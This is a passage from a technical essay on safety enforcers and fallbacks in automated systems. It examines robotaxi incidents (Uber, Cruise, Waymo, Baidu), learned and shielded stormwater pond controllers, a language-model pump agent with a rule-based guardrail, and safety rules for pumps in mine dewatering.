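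At the end of the one-second pause, the system braked up to its limits only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded a warning and slowed the car gradually. However, an emergency began only when braking within the limits was already insufficient, and by the end of the pause an obstacle that hadn't moved would be about 19 metres closer. Braking within the limits could therefore prevent the collision only if the obstacle had moved away or the first calculation had been wrong. The system never braked hard just to reduce the severity of a crash it couldn't prevent.

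Removing the pause alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her when the pause began. Immediate full braking could have stopped it in about 21 metres on that road. But Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, to keep the ride smooth, and the limit also applied in emergencies. Under that limit, the car would still have hit her at 30 mph or more, instead of 39 mph.

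Whenever Uber's system was driving, it switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact. It avoided the collision in 17 of the simulations, mostly because slowing the car gave her time to get out of its way. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a steady walk in a straight line. The car was also travelling at almost exactly 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian function was designed to work. The results are therefore probably optimistic, but they are strong evidence that Uber had disabled a useful safeguard.

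That left the operator as the main safeguard. She was alone in the car because Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn. She looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

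After the crash, Uber removed the pause, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and made the system brake hard even when that would only make a collision less severe. It also changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command should take priority, so that Volvo's braking could stay on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, where the car has much more time to confirm a hazard. The result is therefore only weak evidence that Uber could have avoided false alarms at 45 mph without the pause.

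Needless braking can be serious enough for a recall. The notice *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) covered 1,194 Cruise driving systems that could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. False alarms therefore give engineers a legitimate reason to weaken an enforcer, though the drawback may not appear until a rare emergency. One compromise would be to brake moderately while checking the hazard, which gains time if the hazard is real and does little harm otherwise.

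### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over with a person underneath

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Koopman (2024) assembled a timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from an engineering analysis that Cruise commissioned from the consultancy Exponent.

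| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk; the robotaxi is accelerating towards it |
| −4.8 | The software predicts paths for her and the Nissan that could collide, but does not consider a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead; braking now would avoid her |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
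| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a fault response that slows the car |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres |

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that, after a collision, one part of the software determined whether the car pulled out of traffic or stayed put, based on who else was involved, which part of the car had been hit and how severe the impact seemed. Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second crash. In this case the software classified a frontal impact as a side impact, and the fallback was to pull over.

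Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises two further errors that Exponent found. The system failed to locate the woman and was wrong about the car's own position. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software only briefly detected them after the impact and did not classify or track them.

A shield usually selects its fallback based on the plant's state, but this car's estimate of its state was wrong. A collision makes such errors more likely, because a person very close to the car may be hidden from its sensors. The software should therefore have considered every situation compatible with its data. Staying put was much the better choice unless the software could rule out that a person was underneath, because moving could have killed her, while staying put after a scrape would have blocked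 a lane for a while. Koopman recommends that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it.

A short wait would probably have been enough, because Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened. The car had paused for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman suggests that public criticism of Cruise cars for blocking streets may have encouraged a design that waits so briefly. This is speculation, but Cruise did have an incentive to keep its cars moving, since San Francisco officials had complained repeatedly about stranded robotaxis.

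A much simpler safeguard limited the harm. The woman's body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel spin. This activated a loss-of-traction response, which stopped a manoeuvre that could have continued for up to 30 metres. The response didn't depend on recognising a person, and it worked because it used different information from the software that had misclassified the impact.

Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless systems and reported that, with the updated software, the car would have stayed where it was. It estimated that the old software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven about five million miles by then, so the expected number of such collisions was between 0.05 and 0.5, and ordinary test driving was unlikely to reveal the fault. Engineers would have had to look for it deliberately, for example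 by simulating people in every position around and under the car.

The public learned of the second movement late. An investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the crash. In several of those meetings, Cruise did not mention the dragging aloud and relied on a video to show it, despite a poor internet connection. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the federal investigation, notes that Cruise had since gone out of business.

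### San Francisco, 2025: many cars asking for help at once

Waiting for remote advice would have helped the pedestrian in 2023, but it caused trouble in the same city two years later. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, at which vehicles take turns. Sometimes they also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) described the incident in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission.

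| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark; the cars have no notable difficulty |
| about 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| about 17:00 | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
| about 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the return and parking of cars |
| next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

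Waiting at a dark junction is a reasonable precaution for a single car, because the worker usually replies promptly. But all the cars share the same workers. Suppose ten workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 20 a minute. If 18 requests arrive each minute, most cars won't wait long. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait seven and a half minutes for an answer.

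In a real fleet, waiting cars send no new requests, which slows the growth of the queue, but they also block other cars. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS) pointed out that some robotaxis were obstructing others, so staff might need to release them in a particular order. A system that treats each car separately cannot easily work out that order.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its later filing reports 1,593 stops of at least two minutes by cars that, under the regulator's definition, could not proceed without outside help. During the main period of the outage, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency workers retrieved the other cars. Some stops had ordinary causes such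 as congestion, so these figures do not show how many resulted from the queue.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) gives a harsher account, based on a city hearing in March 2026. It reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. The cars' caution at junctions created a danger elsewhere that no check on an individual car would detect.

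Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". That seems a fair description of the 55 minutes between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. But the cars' design also contributed, because a safe crossing depended on a prompt answer and the car had no good alternative when the answer was late.

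Waymo made two changes that address this. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now alerts its staff, so they can act sooner. Staff can also mark an area as having a power cut, and cars there then ask for confirmation less often. Normally, a signal that looks dark might be a working one that the cameras cannot see properly, so a remote worker's opinion is useful. During a known power cut, the signal probably is dark, and the worker adds less information. The second change is sensible because, unlike Uber's pause in Tempe, it weakens the safeguard only when there is evidence that the car needs it less.

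Many cars could still request help at once for other reasons. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake, which might close roads and disrupt communications as well as power. Waymo told the commission that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's rulemaking needed to address. At the city hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote workers it has for each car, which outsiders would need to know to estimate when a queue will form. Its service continues to grow, and the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved a new passenger safety plan for a larger area and another type of vehicle.

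### Wuhan, 2026: stopping on a fast road

A similar failure in Wuhan, China, put passengers at more direct risk. At about 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police began to receive reports that Baidu robotaxis had stopped in traffic. More than 100 cars stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some were in the middle lanes of elevated ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, and passengers were afraid to get out even though the doors opened. Police attributed the stops to a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries.

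The cause of the Wuhan stoppage is less certain than the cause in San Francisco. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Phoenix news portal (凤凰网), reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, triggering a "minimum risk" response that stopped them where they were. It adds that several rear-end collisions followed and that one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. In FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a passenger says a customer service worker blamed a network fault, which gives the lost-contact explanation some support. But FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu had not published the cause or its remedy.

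If the Phoenix account is right, one external event triggered the same cautious response in many cars in Wuhan, as it did in the San Francisco blackout. Most of the harm in San Francisco came from obstruction, but on a ring road a stationary car is also at risk of being hit. A driver approaching at 20 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 63 metres to stop, and may notice too late that the car ahead isn't moving.

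A car that cannot continue should reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that, despite the name, the industry definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. Rules based on blame, such as RSS, can hide the remaining risk. A robotaxi that has stopped in a lane may have done nothing wrong under RSS when another car hits it from behind, but its passengers are still in danger. The safety of a stop depends on where the car is, which Pek's checker took into account, and also on how long it will stay there and whether others need to get past.

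A car looking for a better place to stop must be able to drive there without outside help. The Phoenix article describes a mandatory Chinese standard, drafted by June 2026, that would require automated driving systems to drive sensibly on their own when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. This would address a weakness that may remain after Waymo's changes, since flagging a power cut in an area presumably helps only cars that can receive the message.

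China suspended new robotaxi authorisations after the Wuhan incident and resumed them in July, San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*. Baidu's cars returned to Wuhan in August, in a restart that FintecDaily describes as limited to outlying districts, away from the busiest central roads. Simpler traffic should make an unexpected stop less disruptive, but without a published explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether the cars would now respond differently to the same fault.

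## Stormwater ponds: preventing overflow under uncertain rain

A robotaxi can stop in an emergency, though sometimes in a bad place, but a stormwater pond has no equivalent action because rainwater keeps flowing in whatever its controller does. The pond's controller has more time to act, since the water usually takes hours to rise, and it can use a weather forecast to prepare.

Detention ponds collect the rain that runs off roofs, streets and car parks and release it slowly into a nearby stream. This protects the stream from erosion, sudden floods and pollutants, most of which cling to small particles that sink while the water stands in the pond. Most ponds have a fixed outlet, but a motorised valve lets a controller hold water back in dry weather and make room before a storm.

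Preventing overflow conflicts with improving water quality. Bowes, Wang and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning-based Real-time Control of Coastal Urban Stormwater Systems to Mitigate Flooding* that draining a pond is the simplest way to stop it flooding. But sediment needs still water to settle, and a rush of water into a shallow pond can stir it up again. Ignoring large storms would not resolve the conflict, because they carry much of the pollution. Roth, Van Pelt and colleagues (2026) report in *Open-Source Real-Time Control for Flooding and Water Quality* that storms of more than two inches (51 mm) brought 37% of the pollutants across 22 sites in the American Mid-Atlantic.

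The safety property is that the water always stays below the pond's emergency overflow. Above that level, water escapes into the stream much faster than the pond's permit allows and may flood land downstream.

### A model of the pond and the rain

Much of the work on learned pond control comes from Aalborg University, where researchers also developed the cruise-control shields. Goorden, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds*, modelled a pond south of Aarhus in Denmark, and they extended the work three years later. The core of both models is a volume balance,

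dV/dt = Q_in − Q_out

where V is the volume of water above the pond's permanent level, Q_in is the flow from the town and Q_out is the flow through the valve. Dividing the net flow by the pond's surface area gives the change in level. If a pond of 2,250 m² takes in 100 litres per second more than it releases, it rises by 16 cm an hour.

Rain reaches the pond with a delay. The model treats the town as a store that fills with rain and releases water to the pond in proportion to the amount it holds.

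The simulated rain alternates between dry and wet intervals. The simulator picks each interval's duration at random from a range of about 10% either side of the expected value, and picks the rain's intensity the same way. On the first day of the Aarhus test, for example, rain starts between 3:30 and 4:16 in the morning and lasts 27 to 33 minutes. The model therefore bounds the disturbance, since a shower can bring at most about 21% more water than expected, when it is both 10% longer and 10% heavier.

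The valve has three settings, and the controller can change it only once an hour. These ponds are usually off the electricity grid, so moving the valve more often would use too much power. Each setting must therefore remain acceptable for the next hour, even though the controller cannot yet measure the rain that will fall.

### From a guarantee to a penalty

In 2021, Goorden and colleagues described a method for minimising pollution while "guaranteeing no emergency overflow", using the same two steps as the 2015 cruise-control work. A game solver would compute a shield, and reinforcement learning would then choose among the strategies the shield allowed.

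According to a footnote, they combined these steps by including the safety condition in the learning query, so the learner looked for a strategy that reached the end of the three days with no overflow. The condition was correct because the total minutes of overflow can never decrease, so a total of zero at the end means that none occurred earlier. But the learner evaluated strategies on a limited number of simulated runs, whereas a game solver would have accounted for all the rain the model permits.

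Goorden, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal control strategies for stormwater detention ponds*, corrected this. They state that "no safety guarantee can be given" and replace the condition with a penalty. The learner now minimises the expected value of

c + 10,000 · o

where o is the number of minutes of overflow and c is the settling cost. The settling cost rises by 1 for every minute that the pond is at its permanent level, by nothing when it is full, and in proportion in between. Over three days it cannot exceed 4,320, so one minute of overflow costs more than twice as much as three days with no stormwater in the pond.

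As with the delivery vehicle's shortcut, even a penalty this large allows the controller to trade some risk of overflow for a lower settling cost. If holding more water lowered that cost by 142, a 1.4% chance of a one-minute overflow would be worth accepting, whereas a shield would not allow it. The penalty also counts minutes rather than volume, so a one-minute trickle incurs the same penalty as a one-minute torrent.

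The penalty also has no effect unless overflows occur in the simulated runs. The 2024 learner used 20 runs to evaluate a strategy, and a strategy that overflowed in 5% of runs would have a 36% chance of completing all 20 without an overflow.

### Results from the Aarhus pond

Goorden and colleagues compared their learned controller with the fixed outlet over three rainy days in September 2019. The pond can hold 300 cm of water above its permanent level. The settling cost depends only on the water level, so it can be converted into an average level, which is easier to picture.

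| Starting level | Control | Probability of overflow (95% interval) | Settling cost | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cm | fixed | 10% to 19% | 2,015 | 160 cm |
| 100 cm | learned | 0% to 5% | 2,157 | 150 cm |
| 0 cm | fixed | 0% to 5% | 2,945 | 95 cm |
| 0 cm | learned | 0% to 7.7% | 2,189 | 148 cm |

When the pond started at 100 cm, the learned controller clearly reduced the risk of overflow, but the settling cost was 7% higher. It kept the pond only 10 cm lower on average, so most of its advantage must have come from choosing when to release water. When the pond started at 0 cm, the controller used the spare room to hold water back and cut the settling cost by 26%. Goorden and colleagues report a slight increase in the probability of overflow in this case, but the two intervals overlap so much that the true probabilities could be equal.

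An upper limit of 5% is also weak evidence of safety, because it would allow an overflow in one of every 20 such rainy periods. The cruise-control shield, by comparison, had no violations in a million test episodes.

Some starting water levels may be too high for any controller to prevent overflow. In 2021 the learner found no strategy without overflow from 150 cm, even though its largest valve setting released one and a half times the permitted 95 litres per second, a limit the 2024 version kept to. Goorden and colleagues suggested using a failure to find such a strategy as a flood warning. In 2024 they added that the pond overflowed from that level in at least 95% of runs when the controller chose its settings at random, and concluded that overflow was very likely under any strategy. The random controller is poor evidence for this, because from 100 cm the pond overflowed in 30% to 40% of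 runs under random control but in at most 5% under the learned controller.

The comparisons between controllers are more trustworthy than the absolute figures, because the two papers give the same rainfall numbers in different units, millimetres per minute in the 2021 paper and centimetres per minute in the 2024 paper. Both also give the area that drains into the pond as 0.59 hectares, which is hardly larger than the pond.

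### Learning a new strategy every hour

A strategy learned in advance depends on a forecast that soon goes out of date. Goorden and colleagues therefore also tested an online version on a second pond, with a surface of 2,250 m², a depth of 2 metres and a catchment of 20 hectares. Every hour, the program read the water level, took a new forecast, learned a strategy for the next 12 hours and applied its first valve setting. Each hourly run took about 8.5 seconds.

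The simple model was used only for learning. In the test, the real pond was represented by the US Environmental Protection Agency's stormwater simulator, which calculates flows in much more detail. This test is more convincing than the first because the controller was run on a system that differed from its own model.

Over two and a half weeks with one spell of heavy rain, the fixed outlet let the pond overflow for 24.1 hours. The learned controller reduced this to 1.2 hours, and its penalty for poor settling was 29% lower. It held much more water than the fixed outlet in dry weather and released it before the storm.

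With a planning horizon of six hours instead of 12, the controller kept the pond high for too long, and the pond overflowed as soon as the heavy rain began. The outlet's flow varies with the square root of the water level, from 98 litres per second when the pond is full to 69 at half depth, so six hours at the largest valve setting lower a full pond by only about 83 cm. But a longer horizon makes learning harder, because there are 729 possible sequences of valve settings over six hours, about 530,000 over 12 hours and 387 million over 18, and Goorden and colleagues gave the learner the same number of simulated runs in each case.

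The forecasts in this test were unusually good. Historical forecasts for Denmark were not available, so Goorden and colleagues constructed forecasts from the rain that actually fell, with 10% uncertainty. A real forecast can miss a storm or place it several hours too late.

### What a shield would allow

None of these studies includes a shield for the second pond, but the volume balance gives a rough estimate of how one would behave. Suppose the disturbance bound is 25 mm of rain falling evenly over three hours, all of it runs off into the pond, and the fully open valve always releases 100 litres per second.

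1. The storm brings 25 mm × 200,000 m² = 5,000 m³ of water, enough to raise the pond by 222 cm.
2. In three hours the open valve releases 1,080 m³, which lowers it by 48 cm.
3. The net rise is 174 cm. The pond is 200 cm deep, so it must start at 26 cm or lower.

A slightly heavier storm, of 30 mm, would cause a net rise of 219 cm, and the pond would overflow from any starting level. The shield would then have no safe set to enforce, as happened with the small tank when the rain bound rose by one unit.

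The rule is stricter still because the controller chooses a setting only once an hour. If the storm begins just after it has chosen a smaller setting, the pond loses most of an hour's drainage. The online pond's other two settings release at most 32 and 2 litres per second. With these settings, the shield would allow the following choices.

| Level now | Valve settings allowed |
|---|---|
| up to 10 cm | low, medium or high |
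| 10 to 15 cm | medium or high |
| 15 to 26 cm | high |
| above 26 cm | none is safe if the storm starts now |

A pond under this rule would be almost empty most of the time, defeating its purpose of holding water back. The shield could allow a higher level only by relying on the forecast. Each hour that is certain to stay dry lets the pond stand 16 cm higher, so six dry hours would allow a level of 122 cm. The guarantee would then depend on the forecast, and a storm arriving four hours early could cause an overflow even if the shield worked correctly.

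The safe set must also account for the period after the storm, when the pond is full and needs 11 hours to drain back to 26 cm. The bound therefore has to include a minimum gap between storms.

The result depends heavily on each simplifying assumption. The outlet's real flow weakens as the water level falls, and accounting for this lowers the safe starting level from 26 cm to about 11 cm, which takes almost 20 hours to drain back to. If all 25 mm of rain fell in the first hour, no starting level would be safe. If half the rain soaked into the ground, however, the pond could start at 137 cm. A shield designer would therefore need good measurements of the catchment for the formal proof to be of much use.

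Choosing which storm to design for is even harder. Roth and colleagues give 1 to 1.5 inches (25 to 38 mm) of rain as the usual design storm for stormwater systems in North Carolina. They also show that Elizabethtown, in the same state, had two storms in two years that should each occur less than once in 1,000 years. No affordable pond could contain such storms, so a shield's rainfall bound has to exclude some storms that will eventually happen.

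Once overflow is unavoidable, every action fails the shield's test, whether the overflow would last an hour or a day. A penalty has an advantage here because a controller trained with one still favours actions that keep the overflow short. A shield could therefore handle storms within the bound, with a penalty-trained controller as the fallback for larger ones. Goorden and colleagues note that the game solver Uppaal Tiga could provide the shield's guarantee if someone translated the pond into a model with whole-number bounds.

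### Noisy water-level sensors

So far the controller has received the exact water level. In *Controlling Stormwater Detention Ponds under Partial Observability*, Kim, Nielsen and colleagues (2022) added random errors to the sensor readings in the Aarhus model and trained controllers on the noisy readings. The total cost was 3,074 without noise. It rose to 3,190 when the errors had a standard deviation of 5, to 3,323 at 10 and to 3,575 at 15, which is 16% above the cost without noise. The standard deviations are presumably in centimetres, the unit of the pond model.

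The uncertainty of the estimates also grew, from ±9 without noise to ±138 at the highest noise level, which suggests some runs went much worse than others. Since the cost combines settling and overflow, the increase could come from a generally lower water level, a few overflows or both.

A shield would need a safety margin to cover the sensor noise. If the sensor's error never exceeds 5 cm, the shield can assume that the water is 5 cm higher than measured. But Kim and colleagues drew the errors for these results from a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, so no margin could cover them all. Even a margin of three standard deviations would be 45 cm at the highest noise level, more than the 26 cm that the 25 mm storm leaves. Averaging several readings would help, since the level changes slowly in dry weather.

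### Several ponds on one stream

A pond can also cause a flood without overflowing, if it releases water at the same time as its neighbours. In a simulation of Norfolk, Virginia, Bowes and colleagues found that rules controlling each pond separately improved water quality but increased total flooding, because the ponds released water without coordination. A learned controller for the whole system reduced flooding by 4% compared with uncontrolled ponds. A second, also trained to hold back sediment, cut the sediment leaving the system by an average of 52%, with about 5% less flooding than the local rules. Both learned controllers had perfect forecasts.

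In *Compositional Control Synthesis for Water Management System*, Kim, Larsen and colleagues compared three ways of controlling three ponds on the Giber Å, a stream near Aarhus. A central controller sets all the valves. Decentralised controllers each observe only their own pond and the stream. Compositional controllers also act separately, but each learns its strategy in a simulation that includes the others' latest strategies. The test covered 12 hours of intense rain.

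| Control | Overflow from ponds (m³) | Overflow from stream (m³) | Computing time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 0 | 0 | 955 |
| Compositional | 0 | 0 | 503 |
| Decentralised | 6,019 | 0 | 379 |
| Fixed, fully open | 0 | 12,690 | none |
| Fixed, half open | 3,826 | 9,443 | none |

The decentralised controllers protected the stream but kept too much water in their own ponds, because each could detect the stream rising but could not predict what the other two would release. The compositional controllers avoided this and took about half the central controller's computing time. If the times cover all 12 hourly updates, each update took the compositional controllers 42 minutes and the central controller 80, which is too slow for a valve that changes every hour.

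The compositional method resembles the platoon shields but lacks their proof. That proof can start from the last car in the platoon, but the ponds have no such starting point because all three affect the same stream and each strategy depends on the other two. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that relearning the strategies may never converge, so they stop after a fixed number of rounds. Overflow is again only penalized in the learning objective, and a storm in which no pond overflows does not show how the ponds would behave in another.

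### A fjord where the penalty was enough

The best case for a penalty comes from Ringkøbing Fjord, a much larger body of water on the Danish west coast. It covers 290 km², and 14 gates separate it from the North Sea. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control*, Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for the gates under three safety rules. The fjord's water level must stay within a 25 cm band, large amounts of seawater may enter only when the wind is strong enough to mix it, and the gates must be closed when the water levels on either side differ by more than a metre.

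Kristjansen and colleagues built the wind and gate rules into the controller as guards, which remove the forbidden options before the learner chooses. This is easy because both rules depend on present measurements, and closing the gates satisfies them at once. A guard for the water level would have to look ahead, as a shield does, because the mistake that pushes the level out of its band may happen hours earlier. For the water level, they used a penalty of 1,000,000 instead.

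In simulations of three scenarios, each lasting three days, the learned controllers kept the fjord within the band all the time. A controller that followed the operators' guidelines kept it there only 63% to 82% of the time, although it never strayed by more than 2 cm. Kristjansen and colleagues then trained 50 controllers for each combination of scenario and penalty, using six penalties between 10 and 1,000,000. The worst of these 900 controllers left the band for about 0.55% of the time, or 24 minutes in three days, and by only a few millimetres. Almost all the violations occurred with penalties below 1,000.

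The fjord's size probably explains much of this success. With the gates closed in January, the streams in the model raise the water level by about 2.6 cm a day, so a controller has days to correct a mistake, whereas the 25 mm storm would raise the small pond by 58 cm an hour. The scenarios were also easy to learn, because the test used the same sea levels and winds as the training, apart from small random variations. The model assumes a flat surface, but strong wind can make readings across the real fjord differ by 70 cm, nearly three times the width of the band. Kristjansen and colleagues plan to add a shield, which their group has already shown to be feasible for similar systems.

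### A language model with the old rules as fallback

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rule-based to Agentic*, used two language-model agents to run seven pumps in a simulated sewer network in eastern China. One agent reads official weather warnings, and the other combines them with sensor readings and written operating experience to decide which pumps to start before the rain. Across ten real rainfall events, the agents reduced flooding and sewer overflow by 69% to 91% compared with the existing rules, which start a pump only when the water in its tank reaches a set level.

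A guardrail checks each recommendation. It rejects changes made more than an hour before the expected rain, checks the timing against sensor readings, and tests whether the action meets the written specifications. If a check fails, the existing rules stay in control.

This is structured like a Simplex architecture but lacks its guarantee, because the existing rules let between 25,000 and 208,000 m³ of water escape in each of the ten events. The guardrail cannot prevent a flood that those rules would also have allowed. It can stop a strange or badly timed command, which is useful with a language model because Tian and colleagues found that replacing words in the prompt with synonyms changed the results.

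### Ponds in operation

Forecast-controlled ponds already exist outside simulators. *Smart Stormwater Management at the Ford Campus in Dearborn, Michigan* (Smith and Marchese, 2025) describes a pond whose automatic valve lowers the water before storms. In its first year, the pond retained 82% of its inflow, compared with 42% in a model of the same pond without active control. Marchese works for Opti, which supplies the control technology.

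The pond was online for 99% of the year and in automatic mode for 95.4% of it. This is good for outdoor equipment, but it leaves nearly four days without a connection and about 17 days without automatic control. A shield would need a safe valve position for these periods, which may well coincide with storms because storms can cut power and communications.

*Real Time Controls of Stormwater Facilities in Oregon* (Nelson and Poresky, 2026) describes a longer trial of the same supplier's technology. A public utility there fitted two ponds in 2016 and has since completed two more projects. During a storm, the system recalculates the smallest sufficient release every minute, so it can react to unexpected rain much sooner than the hourly Danish controllers. *Real-time control of retention basins for stormwater management and Rainwater Reuse* (Knutsson, 2025), a study in Gothenburg, found that using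 forecasts reduced overflow by up to half compared with fixed rules. That result comes from a simulation, but an experiment agreed closely with it.

These projects show that the valves, sensors and forecasts work in practice. Their systems calculate releases from forecasts and water levels, so the projects provide little evidence about learned controllers, and they provide none about shields. The benefit is hard to measure even for these simpler systems, because nobody can observe what the same pond would have done in the same storm with a fixed outlet. The Michigan comparison uses a model to estimate this. Roth and colleagues are taking another approach at six ponds in North Carolina, where they monitored flows and water quality for a year before fitting the valves. The weather will differ between the two periods, but both sets of measurements will come from real ponds.

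## Pumps in mines and drinking-water networks

The pond controllers avoided overflow only because their training penalised it. Researchers working on a mine used the same family of tools but blocked unsafe actions. Water collects in a mine's underground reservoirs, and pumps lift it level by level to the surface. An overflowing reservoir can flood the workings, and an empty one lets in air that can damage the pump.

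The pumping takes a lot of electricity. A typical deep mine uses up to 27 million litres of water a day (Oberholzer, 2015, *Best practices for automation and control of mine dewatering systems*). Lifting that much water by one kilometre takes about 74 MWh, even with perfectly efficient pumps. Where electricity prices change from hour to hour, a mine can save money by letting its reservoirs fill while power is expensive and emptying them when it is cheap. A conventional threshold controller starts the pump at a high water mark and stops it at a low one, regardless of the price.

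### A shield for a mine with several levels

In *Efficient Multi-level Mine Dewatering Using UPPAAL Stratego*, Naeem, Seceleanu and colleagues (2026) trained a controller on forecast inflows and the next day's electricity prices to minimise pumping costs without switching the pumps too often. Kristjansen and colleagues explain that UPPAAL Stratego, the reinforcement-learning branch of the UPPAAL tools, divides continuous quantities such as the water level into regions, estimates the value of each action in each region, and refines the regions as it learns. The result is a decision tree that gives the best-rated action for any state.

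A pre-shield removed unsafe actions during training, so the researchers did not have to add a safety penalty that would distort the training objective. In simulation, the learned controller operated safely in all scenarios and used up to 40% less energy than a threshold controller the researchers had built as a baseline.

The 40% saving is the best case, and it is surprising that it is a saving in energy. Pumping at cheaper hours saves money, but lifting a cubic metre of water by 100 metres takes at least 0.27 kWh at any time of day. The energy saving must therefore come from something else, such as running the pumps more efficiently or leaving more water in the reservoirs at the end of the simulation. The mine would still have to pump that extra water later.

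Naeem and colleagues also proved that the pre-shield is maximally permissive with respect to a "monotonicity safety objective", meaning that it blocks no more than this objective requires. Monotonicity here presumably means that more water never reduces the risk of flooding. If so, a pump that may stay off at one level may also stay off at every lower level, and a single threshold can replace a grid of cells. The pre-shield could still block actions that the reservoir limits allow if the objective is stricter than those limits.

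### The rule for one reservoir

The simplest rule of this kind follows from the volume of water. A pump may stay off for the next control period only if

h + q · T / A ≤ H

where h is the present level, q the largest possible inflow, T the control period, A the reservoir's surface area and H the highest permitted level.

Suppose the reservoir has an area of 100 m² and a maximum level of 4 metres, at most 50 m³ flows in per hour, and the controller decides once an hour. With the pump off, the level can rise by 0.5 metres before the next decision, so the pump may stay off at levels up to 3.5 metres. If the pump removes 80 m³ an hour and the level must not fall below 1 metre, the pump may run only at 1.8 metres or above, because the inflow might stop. Between 1.8 and 3.5 metres, the learned controller can switch the pump on or off according to the electricity price. Starting from 1 metre, it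 can keep the pump off for six hours even at the largest inflow, which is long enough to avoid an evening price peak.

Looking one hour ahead is enough because the pump can remove water faster than the largest inflow adds it. If it couldn't, the safe set would be empty, as it was for the small tank in heavier rain.

A limit on pump starts leaves the controller much less freedom. If the pump has to stay off for at least three hours after stopping, the level can rise by 1.5 metres in that time, so the pump may stop only at 2.5 metres or below. If it also has to run for at least three hours after starting, it can lower the level by 2.4 metres, so it may start only at 3.4 metres or above. It must start above 3.5 metres in any case, so the controller can choose when to start only within a 10-centimetre band. A designer may therefore prefer to penalise frequent starts and enforce only the water-level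 limits, since extra starts wear the pump but do not cause flooding.

### Why two reservoirs need a joint check

Now suppose this pump empties into a second reservoir on the level above, with the same area and the same 4-metre limit. Up to 30 m³ an hour also seeps in there directly, and its own pump sends 90 m³ an hour to the surface. The upper reservoir stays within its limit if

h₂ + (q₂ + p₁ − p₂) · T / A₂ ≤ H₂

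where h₂, q₂, A₂ and H₂ describe the upper reservoir as before, p₁ is the flow from the lower pump (80 or 0) and p₂ the flow to the surface (90 or 0).

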